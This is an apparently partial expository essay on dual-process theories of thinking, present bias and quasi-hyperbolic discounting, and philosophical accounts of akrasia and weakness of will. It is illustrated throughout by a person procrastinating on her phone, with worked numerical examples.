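De Neys thinks most logical intuitions come from practice. Children, for example, work at fractions slowly until comparing them becomes automatic. Hearing that an answer is wrong seems to do much less. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave half their participants feedback on a series of bat-and-ball problems. On average, the feedback helped no more than repeating the problems, though a few people improved consistently. These people also spent longer thinking after learning they were wrong.

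The model explains why so many first answers are right and why people who get the problem wrong may feel unsure. But like resource rationality, it can fit almost any answer if researchers infer the strengths from the answers. To test it, they need a separate measure, such as confidence or response time.

### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that people follow rules both when they use intuition and when they deliberate, so one theory can cover both. They also counted six pairs of opposite features, such as conscious and unconscious, that dual-process theorists had listed. These features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two combinations would exist if there were just two kinds of thinking and the features always went together.

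Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist predicts such perfect alignment, and that few theories in psychology could meet that standard. They agree that both types follow rules in some sense, because any process that a computer can model does, but that doesn't show that a single mechanism produces both. They think the better evidence is that time pressure, memory load and intelligence affect the two types differently. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, objects that their account of defaults and interventions looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

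In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued again that the features assigned to each type of mental process do not reliably occur together. Dividing all cars into manual convertibles and automatic hard-tops would be a mistake, because either body can come with either gearbox. Mental processes also mix their features. An experienced driver, for example, steers intentionally but with little effort. Several dual-process theorists, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that their theories need only a defining feature, and that the others may vary.

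The narrower definition is still in use. *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review, defines Type 2 thinking by its need for working memory and its focus on hypothetical situations, and treats slowness and consciousness only as tendencies. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, also from 2025, argues that the usual explanation of the bat-and-ball problem is too simple, and examines the whole spread of people's answers as well as the most common wrong one.

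Evans and Stanovich's reply works, but it makes the theory less useful for judging people. If Type 1 thinking is only automatic thinking, then the fact that Ruth picked up the phone automatically doesn't show whether she was wrong to do it.

### When the quick answer is better

Automatic responses tend to serve people well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where people have had plenty of practice with reliable cues and nobody is arranging those cues to exploit them. A nurse who has seen hundreds of infections may be right to worry about a patient before she can say why. In a hostile environment, the familiar cues are missing or somebody else controls them. Evans and Stanovich give the example of a supermarket that arranges its floor to increase revenue. Ruth's phone, with its buzzes and red badges, is probably a hostile environment too.

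People can also use slow thinking to defend an answer they reached without it. Peter Wason's best-known puzzle uses four cards, showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choices are the A and the 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 can break the rule. About one person in ten chooses them. Many choose the A and the 3, apparently because the rule mentions both.

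When Wason and Evans asked people to explain their choices, those who had simply matched the rule justified their choices with logic. Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has given matching as a reason. The people who matched were deliberating sincerely, but their deliberation hadn't produced their answers.

Ruth may be doing something similar if she decides that she writes better in the mornings only because she wants a reason to stay on the sofa. Her judgement would then agree with her action because she had formed it to fit the action. For Arpaly's chemistry student, Emily, the impulse to quit was a better guide than her reasoning.

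### From wrong answers to broken plans

In the bat-and-ball problem, people who work out that the ball costs 5 cents almost never write down 10. The difficulty is finding the answer, and Ruth has already found hers by eight o'clock. Evans has pointed out that conscious thinking does not necessarily control behaviour, but to explain her evening we also need to know when it fails to.

A 1994 experiment by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein comes closer to her case. They offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held ten beans, one of them red, and the large bowl held a hundred, fewer than ten of them red. Many people drew from the large bowl, including some who said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

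Describing self-control as slow thinking that holds back fast impulses may repeat the correction account's mistake. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports simple tests of control in which people gave two answers. One was the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it at once, under pressure. If self-control in daily life is similar, people who keep to their plans may mostly have habits that suit those plans, and may seldom need to fight an impulse. However, naming ink colours is very different from leaving a phone alone all evening, so the finding may not carry over.

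In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modeled this conflict by describing a person as a series of doers, who each care only about the present moment, and a planner, who cares about all of them. The planner can influence a doer with guilt or pride, or can set rules that leave the doer less choice. In a related 2006 model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, a long-run self can override a short-run self but loses some utility by doing so. (Psychologists disagree about whether willpower also runs out with use.) Other researchers have since used two selves to model people who spend longer on social media than they want to.

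Suppose scrolling is worth 5 to Ruth tonight and nothing tomorrow, while writing is worth 1 tonight and 8 tomorrow. The doer compares 5 with 1 and scrolls. The planner compares the totals, 5 and 9, and wants her to write, but will override the doer only if doing so lowers her total by less than 4. If it would lower her total by 6, the planner does better to let her scroll. If leaving the phone at the office would lower it by only 2, the planner should arrange that in the afternoon.

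The model explains well why people limit their own later choices in advance. But it explains Ruth's choice at eight no better than the effort of putting down the phone did, because her better judgement should already have accounted for how hard it would be to override the doer.

### Does the brain have two ways of valuing rewards?

In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned people's brains while they chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Parts of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the options was available immediately. Areas of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which are involved in planning and calculation, were active regardless of the delay. When people chose to wait even though they could have had a reward immediately, these areas were relatively more active than the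 limbic ones. The team concluded that separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards, and Evans and Stanovich later cited the result as evidence for two types of thinking.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this conclusion in 2007. They offered people $20 now or a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. The $20 never changed, so any change in brain activity between choices had to come from the delayed sum. They used each person's choices to calculate how much each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in the reward areas that McClure's team had linked to immediate rewards rose and fell with this value. As the delay grew, it dropped more steeply in impatient people than in patient people.

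These areas therefore respond to delayed rewards too. Kable and Glimcher's result also suggests a simpler explanation of the 2004 scans. People value a reward more when they can have it immediately, so an area that tracks value in general will be more active when a reward is immediate. This is strong evidence against a separate system for immediate rewards, and so a strong reason not to use the 2004 scans as evidence for dual-process theory.

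Even if people value all options on a single scale, a separate process of control could still affect what they choose. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the left prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, though they rated the immediate and delayed rewards just as they had before. Choosing differently without valuing the options differently is much closer to what happened to Ruth at eight than a wrong answer about a bat and a ball is.

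## Present bias and plans that change when the moment comes

Ruth planned at lunch to write her report that evening, but at seven she preferred her phone, though she had learned nothing new about the report or the deadline in between. Present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now, can explain the switch without assuming a second self or a separate process of control. Economists who use it keep the standard theory of choice and change only its account of how people discount the future.

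### Why steady impatience never reverses a plan

Most people would rather have good things sooner and bad things later. The traditional model of this is exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies the weight of an outcome by the same number, δ. If δ is 0.9 per week, a pleasure counts for 0.9 of its full value when it is a week away and 0.81 at two weeks. A lower δ means a more impatient person.

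People who discount the future at a constant rate may be very impatient, but they never drop a plan merely because its date has arrived. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would be inclined to put the work off.

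Exponential discounting can't produce that change. Let δ be the discount factor for two weeks, and let April 1 be *n* two-week periods away. Seven hours of work on April 1 then weighs 7δⁿ, and eight hours two weeks later weighs 8δⁿ⁺¹. Dividing both by δⁿ leaves 7 and 8δ, so the choice doesn't depend on *n*. Both in February and on April 1, someone whose δ is above 0.875 prefers the seven hours, and someone whose δ is below 0.875 prefers the eight.

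In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked whether people will keep to a plan if they are free to reconsider it. His work suggested that they often won't if they don't discount at a constant rate. Psychologists, including Richard Herrnstein and George Ainslie, then studied how animals and people weigh delayed rewards. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, took their results to mean that discounting is roughly hyperbolic, that is, steep over short delays and gentle over long ones.

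In the simplest hyperbolic formula, an outcome *t* periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where a higher *k* means more impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.2 per fortnight. On February 1, about four fortnights before the first date, the seven hours of work on April 1 have a weight of 7/1.8 = 3.89 and the eight hours on April 15 have a weight of 8/2 = 4, so doing the work earlier looks better. On April 1 the weights are 7 and 8/1.2 = 6.67, so putting it off looks better. The person's preference changes about four weeks before April 1, when both weights are 5.

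### The β–δ formula

Economists mostly use a simpler version, in which a person values a series of outcomes at

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …).

Here *u*₀ is the utility of what happens now, *u*₁ is the utility one period later, and so on. As before, δ discounts each period of delay. The new number, β, discounts everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion, however far off it is. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting, and if β is less than 1, the person has present bias.

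Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed this form of discounting in 1968, and David Laibson turned it into the standard model of self-control problems in the 1990s. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Laibson pointed out that people who discount this way have a reason to restrict their own later choices, for example by keeping savings in assets that take time to sell.

In a lecture, Laibson (2018) set β at ½ and δ at 1 to show where the inconsistency comes from. From today's perspective, an hour of boring work counts for half whether it is done tomorrow or the day after, so a person has no preference between the two days. When tomorrow comes, work done that day counts in full and work done the day after still counts for half, so the person prefers to postpone it.

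The two formulas give different predictions of when people change their minds. With a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1, the seven hours in April weigh 5.6 and the eight hours weigh 6.4 every day through March 31. The later date looks better only on April 1, when the seven hours count in full. Ainslie complains in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that economists settled on the β-δ form because it keeps the mathematics manageable, not because it fits experience.

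Ruth's evening fits it fairly well. We can keep the planner's figures (5 tonight for scrolling, and 1 tonight plus 8 tomorrow for writing) and assume that her β is 0.4 and her δ is 1. At lunch the whole evening is still in the future, so scrolling is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and writing is worth 0.4 × (1 + 8) = 3.6. At seven, scrolling is worth the full 5, and writing is worth 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2.

The formula is less helpful for understanding her choice at eight o'clock, because it gives her a single ranking at each moment, and scrolling still comes first. Her judgement that she ought to write may follow the ranking she would have without β, but we would still need to explain why she acts on the ranking that includes β.

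### Four Saturdays

The harm present bias does depends partly on whether people anticipate it. A naive person expects to have no present bias in future, while a sophisticated person knows exactly how much they will have. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two in an example that would suit Ruth.

Suppose someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. The report brings the same reward at work whichever Saturday it is written, so the choice depends only on these losses. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, the person counts a loss in full on the day it happens and at half its size before then.

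A consistent person, whose β is 1, compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 as they stand and writes on the first Saturday.

The naive person always expects to write next week. On the first Saturday, missing today's film is a loss of 3 and missing next week's seems a loss of only 2.5, so they go to the cinema. They reason the same way on the next two Saturdays and end up missing the film they most wanted to see.

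The sophisticated person works backwards. They know that on the third Saturday, missing the great film would be a loss of 8, while missing the last one would seem like a loss of only 6.5, so they would put off writing until the fourth. On the second Saturday, they will therefore be choosing between a loss of 5 if they write that day and one that seems like 6.5 if they wait, and they will write. Knowing this, they can safely go to the cinema on the first Saturday.

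| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cost of waiting, to the naive person | Cost of waiting, to the sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so waits | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so waits |
| Second | 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4, so waits | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so writes |
| Third | 8 | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so waits | 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so would wait |
| Fourth | 13 | Must write | Would have to write |

The two people have identical preferences, and on the first Saturday they do the same thing for the same reason. The sophisticated one ends up better off by 8 because of foresight.

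Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the person has a free ticket for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in the order they are shown. A consistent person waits for the last one. A naive person plans to wait too, but gives in on the third Saturday, when the great film is worth 8 and the last one, at half its value, seems worth 6.5. A sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would take 5 that day over half of 8. Because they foresee that as well, on the first Saturday they take 3 over half of 5 and use the ticket on the mediocre film.

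Sophisticated people may do unpleasant work earlier than a consistent person would, because they don't trust themselves to do it at the best time. So handing in a report early doesn't prove that someone has no present bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated about their own self-control. People pay for alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs, which would be pointless if they expected to control themselves, but they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow.

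O'Donoghue and Rabin judge how well people do in these examples from the viewpoint of an earlier date, when the person has nothing to decide and gives every later day equal weight. They admit that comparing welfare is difficult in principle when preferences change, but consider this viewpoint the natural one for self-control problems.

### Why money is a poor test

Most early estimates of present bias came from choices about money. A researcher might ask what payment today would be as good as $50 in a month, and then what payment in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. A person who gives a smaller answer to the first question seems to give extra weight to today.

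Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, explain why choices between money now and money later can be a misleading measure of present bias. The β in the formula applies to experiences, such as eating a meal or doing a dull job, and people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Suppose someone with plenty of money in the bank can have either $20 today or $22 in three weeks. Even if their β is very low, they should take the $22 and pay for tonight's pizza from their account. Their choice shows how the interest rate the experimenter offers compares with the rates at which they can save and borrow. It shows how much they value having pizza tonight only if they would spend the $20 at once and have no other money.

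Trust and convenience also affect whether people take money now or wait, because a payment due in a month depends on the researcher keeping a promise and the participant bothering to collect it. When researchers made later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones, inconsistent choices about money nearly disappeared on average.

Experiments that use money may measure present bias better among people who have little of it. In an experiment with 697 low-income high school students in China, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food. The measures also predicted how much alcohol the students drank and how well they did at school. Perhaps teenagers with little money spend it as soon as they get it, much as they would eat a snack right away.

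### Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick and colleagues used work instead, because people can't save boring tasks in a bank as they can money. They recruited 102 students at Berkeley for seven weeks. The students copied out rows of blurred Greek letters and cleared lines in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Those who completed everything received $100 in the last week, so their pay didn't depend on when they worked.

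In the first week the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, under five different exchange rates. Depending on the rate, each task done in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same choices again, without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then picked one of each student's choices at random and held the student to it, with a 90% chance that it came from week 2. Everyone had to do ten tasks of each kind every week before choosing, so they knew how tedious the work was and couldn't avoid logging in on one of the dates by moving all their tasks to the other.

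The 80 students in the main analysis planned to do an average of 26.6 tasks in week 2. When the day came, they chose to do an average of 24.1, about 9% fewer.

To get from there to β, the researchers also had to estimate how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up, which they inferred from the students' responses to the exchange rates. They found that the cost of a day's work rises roughly as the number of tasks to the power of 1.59, counting the compulsory ten. Their estimate of β was 0.89, with a δ of almost exactly 1. Someone with these values who can exchange tasks one for one will plan to do 25 in each week. On the day, they choose the number of tasks *e* that minimises

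(*e* + 10)^1.59 + 0.89 × (60 − *e*)^1.59,

which is between 21 and 22. They leave the rest for next week.

The same students also divided $20 between different dates, with immediate payments made in cash. For money, β was 0.97, or 0.99 when the researchers used only the choices with a three-week delay. Students' present bias about money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias about work (−0.05).

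### How strong is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In every experiment, people divided a budget of money or work between two dates, as the Berkeley students did. In the analysis that accounts for multiple estimates from the same study, the average β was 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort.

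Averages like these will exaggerate present bias if researchers tend not to publish results that show none. One sign of this is that less precise studies find stronger effects, and Imai and colleagues found some of that pattern, particularly for effort. They tried three corrections. Two gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, but the third gave 0.99, which was indistinguishable from no bias. The effort figures rest on only 24 estimates from nine studies, so it isn't surprising that the methods disagree.

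In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) included 86 studies, regardless of method. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias about effort was stronger than about money but weaker than about things people consume. An earlier version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), covered 62 papers, and only 13 of its 81 estimates concerned anything other than money. The estimate for money is therefore probably based on much more data than the more interesting estimate of 0.75.

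That earlier version also found stronger present bias among adults in general than among university students. The effort experiment may therefore understate present bias in the wider population, since its participants were Berkeley students willing to wait seven weeks for $100.

The results also depend on how long "now" lasts. Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias about money in experiments that paid people before they left than in those that paid them later the same day. They also cite work by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours considerably reduced present bias. So at lunch, Ruth probably already thinks of seven o'clock as "later".

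A β of 0.75 means that a pleasure now counts for a third more than the same pleasure later. This is a large bias, but much weaker than in the textbook examples. At this level, even the naive person would write on the first Saturday, because he would lose 3 by missing that film and would seem to lose 3.75 by missing the next. Ruth would write too, since at seven writing would be worth 1 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 to her, against 5 for scrolling.

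A weak bias can still ruin her evening if she decides in small steps. Suppose her β is 0.9 and starting at seven would take 10 units of effort. Every quarter of an hour she waits adds 0.5 as she tires, and she must start by eleven. At seven, starting at a quarter past seems to take 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45 units, which is less than 10, so she decides to wait until then. At a quarter past she makes the same decision again. If she is naive, she keeps putting it off until eleven, when starting takes 18 units. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the delays and starts at half past seven, when it takes 11. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved more generally that when a task's costs are immediate, a small present bias can do serious harm only to naive people.

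### A change of mind or a change in the facts?

People sometimes revise a plan because their circumstances have changed, rather than because of present bias. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20% chose a healthy one. Many economists have treated this as a standard example of people going back on their plans.

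Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people with no present bias could have produced the same figures. For example, people might feel so full on one day in five that they prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit on the other four days. Anybody who doesn't yet know which kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's expected advantage, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, is negative. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, will choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, only 20% will want it, and everyone who switches will switch to the unhealthy one.

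The story is contrived, but the problem extends to the effort experiments. Strack and Taubinsky take an imaginary data set in which people plan to do half their work in the first period but, when it arrives, do 45% of the total on average, which is close to what the Berkeley students did. They then vary the assumptions about how quickly work becomes unpleasant and when people learn how hard it will be. Under the assumptions researchers usually make, β is 0.82 or 0.67. Under others that fit the data equally well, it ranges from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean a bias towards the future.

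Augenblick and colleagues had considered this objection. When the students made their second choices, they had about eight hours left on average before the midnight deadline, so few of them can have run out of time. In the researchers' simulations, uncertainty about how hard the work would be generally made present bias look weaker than it was. Students with more present bias about work were also more likely to commit to their early plans when doing so was free, whereas people who expect to learn something new should want to stay flexible. Strack and Taubinsky reply that other kinds of uncertainty can raise or lower the estimate of present bias, and that the data on who chose to commit hardly narrow the range of possible estimates.

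Strack and Taubinsky also prove that researchers can infer little from a changed plan without further assumptions. Suppose people have a favourite way of dividing the work and like other divisions less the further they are from it. If they plan in advance to do half the work on a given day, researchers can rule out consistency only if, when the day comes, they always want to do less than half, however the day turns out. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind that has found this.

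Researchers therefore need to ask the same person about the same dates twice, but doing so is not sufficient. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows why they need to ask twice. Halevy asked students in Vancouver how much they would want in a week instead of $100 now, and how much they would want in five weeks instead of $100 in four. Four weeks later, he asked them again about $100 now or more in a week. Many researchers had asked only the first two questions and assumed that anyone whose answers differed would later change their mind.

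That assumption often failed. Of 117 students, 15 gave different answers to the first two questions but kept to their plan four weeks later. Another 25 gave the same answer to both and then changed it. People with stable present bias would demand more to wait when the $100 is immediate, demand the same amount each time it is, and therefore abandon their plan. Only three students did all of this. Halevy used money, with all its problems, and many of those who changed their minds may have been short of cash that week. But his results are evidence against inferring present bias from a single set of answers.

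To measure present bias when people learn something new before they act, researchers need something whose value to people stays the same whatever they learn. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can identify inconsistency if people can price their options in something like this. Money paid far in the future would work, because it is still in the future when the day of the choice comes. Suppose someone will find out only on the day whether an hour's work is easy or hard, with even odds. In advance, they want $20 for doing it. If they are consistent, they might ask for $15 on an easy day and $25 on a hard one, which averages $20. If they have a β of 0.8, they still discount the money on the day but no longer discount the work, so they ask for $18.75 or $31.25 instead. These average $25, and dividing 20 by 25 gives the β of 0.8.

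In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing first two days ahead and again just before they had to start. They showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. Most experiments carry out only one of a person's choices, picked at random, so they may well underestimate present bias.

Even the pricing method can't distinguish present bias from a mistaken forecast. People who always expect to be less busy than they turn out to be will ask for too little in advance and more on the day, just as people with present bias do. The economist Matthew Gibson and his coauthors tried to separate the two by giving people information about their own past choices. They concluded that present bias could not be the only source of the inconsistency, and that the results fitted excessive optimism about free time. If Ruth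 is too optimistic about her free time, a note of how long her last three reports took might help her more than hiding the phone.

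## Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement

In the β–δ formula, Ruth has only one ranking of her options at eight o'clock, so she has no separate judgement to act against. Plato's Socrates reaches much the same conclusion in the *Protagoras*, where he says that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to them will continue on their present one. If he is right, Ruth doesn't believe she ought to write, even if she tells herself that she ought to.

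Aristotle thought people do act against what they know, and blamed passion for it. His exact meaning is uncertain, but he compared the akratic person to a drunk man muttering the verses of Empedocles, who can say the words without taking them in. This comes close to Socrates' view that no one knowingly acts against their own judgement, because the more passion weakens Ruth's grasp of why she should write, the less she is acting against hers.

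### Hare's argument that it never happens

In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended Socrates' conclusion that no one willingly acts against their own judgement of what is best. He based his argument on what it means to judge that one ought to do something.

1. Judgements such as "I ought to write" are meant to guide conduct.
2. To do so, a judgement has to settle, as a matter of logic, the question of what to do.
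3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me write", answers that question. Anyone who accepts "I ought to write" must therefore accept "Let me write" too.
4. Someone who sincerely accepts a command to themselves, and is able to carry it out now, does so.

It follows that if Ruth can write and doesn't, she doesn't judge that she ought to. Hare believes it would be a contradiction for her to think otherwise, so her scrolling is more than just good evidence of what she thinks.

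Hare explained people who seem to act against their own judgement in two ways. Some are unable to do what they think best, as he believed Medea was when her rage overwhelmed her. Others say they ought to do something, but use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say they ought to do it.

Both kinds of people exist, but they don't seem to account for every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a college dinner where there is one portion of ice cream per person and he takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down. Austin said that people often give in to temptation calmly, and even with finesse. Ruth is also calm, and her reasons for writing are her own.

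Although Hare called step 4 a tautology, anyone who finds Austin's story believable has to reject it or one of the steps before it. But Hare warned that if judging an action best had no special connection with doing it, leaving the best action undone would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another. Michael Bratman argued similarly in 1979 that, on such a view, thinking about what would be best would have no more to do with action than thinking about what would be chic, which matters only to people who care about being chic. So an account of akrasia has to explain why people's judgements normally settle what they do, and how they can fail to do so.

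### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

Donald Davidson tried to do both in 1970, in the paper that shaped the modern debate. He said that a person who does *b* acts incontinently, his word for akratically, if and only if

- they do *b* intentionally,
- they believe that they could do something else, *a*, and
- they judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*.

This definition doesn't mention pleasure or vice. In Davidson's example, he has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, missing one night won't matter much, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but he feels so strongly that he ought to brush his teeth that he gets up and brushes them.

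Davidson was certain that people do such things. He thought philosophers had denied it because of two attractive principles:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, then they will do *a* if they do either one intentionally.
- **P2.** If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then they want to do *a* more than *b*.

Ruth judges that writing would be better than scrolling, so by P2 she wants to write more than she wants to scroll. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she won't intentionally scroll, yet she does.

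Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered". People start to deliberate by judging their options in the light of particular reasons. Ruth thinks that writing is better in the light of the deadline, and that scrolling is better in the light of how tired she is. These judgements don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a reason. She can then judge that writing is better in the light of everything she considers relevant. Davidson pointed out that this is still a judgement about what a set of reasons supports, so it doesn't logically entail the unconditional judgement that writing is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic person to a detective who sees that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that he did it.

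P2 applies only to unconditional judgements. According to Davidson, Ruth judges that her reasons as a whole favour writing, but judges unconditionally that scrolling is better, and acts on the unconditional judgement. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken a rule of rationality he called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to them. She has a reason to scroll, since it is pleasant, but in her own judgement she has no reason to scroll rather than write.

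Bratman tested this solution with a character called Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam never reached the unconditional judgement in favour of abstaining, but Sam doesn't sound as if he is waiting for more evidence.

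A defender of Davidson could reply that Sam may only be reporting what his reasons support, since he mentions their strength. But if nothing Sam says could show that he has judged unconditionally, only his drinking shows what his unconditional judgement is, and Davidson's view would be very close to Hare's. Most philosophers who have since written on the subject think Davidson didn't explain how akrasia is possible. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) says his solution merely rephrases the problem, and recommends giving up P2.

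### Wanting something more than one values it

Alfred Mele rejected P2 in 1987. He argued that how strongly people want something can differ from how highly they rate it. For example, a reward that seems close can motivate people far more than they think it deserves. This resembles present bias, but Mele adds a separate evaluation that the want can conflict with, which Ruth's single ranking lacked. Michael Stocker had argued in 1979 that mood, energy and interest also come between evaluating an action and being motivated to do it. His account fits Sam, who is depressed.

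But if Ruth's desire for the phone can be much stronger than she thinks it should be, she may not be free to resist it. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that weak-willed people, like compulsive people, cannot resist their desires. Suppose Ruth could have put the phone down. If she chose not to resist, Watson says, she had changed her mind about what was best. If she tried too feebly, she may have thought that trying harder wasn't worth the effort, which again means she had changed her mind. Or she may have underestimated the effort it would take, which is a different mistake from weakness of will. Watson thought weak-willed people are still to blame, because they should have developed a normal capacity for self-control, which would have been enough to resist.

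The argument assumes that anyone who chooses not to resist must have judged that resisting isn't best. Mele would deny this, since he thinks people can choose against their judgement. Ruth also behaves like someone who can stop scrolling. If her manager had phoned at nine, she would have stopped at once. Watson could answer that the call would have given her a new motive, and that she couldn't have stopped without one. But few people would call a desire irresistible if a phone call could overcome it.

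Someone who gives up P2 can still hold that judging an action best is linked to motivation. Michael Smith proposed a weaker link in 1994, according to which anyone who judges an action best is either motivated to do it or irrational. Judging a stone the roundest has no such link, since nobody is irrational for leaving the roundest stone on the ground. Ruth's judgement can therefore have a special role in her reasoning even on the nights when it doesn't motivate her.

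### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton sees weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, and thinks philosophers have concentrated on the wrong failure. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) imagines someone who is convinced that he should give up meat but eats it anyway. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing to steaks, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop and never will, he is akratic, but Holton doesn't think we would call him weak-willed. Sticking to a resolution can also be a mistake. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, should probably drink if the thirst becomes terrible.

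Temptation often changes people's judgement before they abandon a resolution, so they don't act against it when they give in. Holton calls this judgement shift. His evidence includes an experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could have a sweet straight away or wait for one they liked more. According to Metapsychology's review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, children who were especially tempted came to value their favourite less if they had originally liked the two sweets almost equally. When the reward for waiting was much bigger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen their resolve.

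If temptation corrupts judgement, reconsidering a resolution is risky. Holton compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He recommends that people remind themselves of their resolution without reconsidering it. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one biscuit at once or two if they waited for an adult to return. They were much worse at waiting when they could see either reward. Those who held out sometimes repeated their plan under their breath, but mostly they distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or, in one case, falling asleep.

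Holton describes a resolution as an intention to do something plus a second intention not to be deflected from it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention just as easily as the first. If Ruth can talk herself out of writing at seven, she can also talk herself out of her decision not to reconsider.

Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, doubts that breaking a resolution is irrational in itself. He describes a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, although they would do him no harm. When someone serves him one, he decides that he should enjoy himself more and eats it. He gives in to the inclination he had resolved to overcome, but he also corrects a mistake. Tenenbaum thinks that revising a resolution is weak-willed when the person believes they shouldn't trust their own reasoning when tempted but trusts it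 anyway, which would make it a case of akrasia. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) similarly treats a broken resolution as a failed attempt to deal with akrasia.

Ruth may have failed in both ways. If she thought at seven, even briefly, that an evening on her phone would be fine, her judgement had shifted and she gave up her plan. By eight her judgement had shifted back, but she kept scrolling and so acted against it.

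### Ainslie's personal rules

Holton thinks keeping a resolution takes willpower, an ability separate from the strength of a person's desires. George Ainslie thinks desires can be enough if people see each choice as a precedent for later ones. A smoker who wants to quit can reason that one more cigarette will do little harm and that he can still quit tomorrow. But if he believes that smoking this one means he will go on smoking, he weighs his whole future health against a few minutes' pleasure. Ainslie calls the resulting policies personal rules and describes the process as bargaining with one's future selves.

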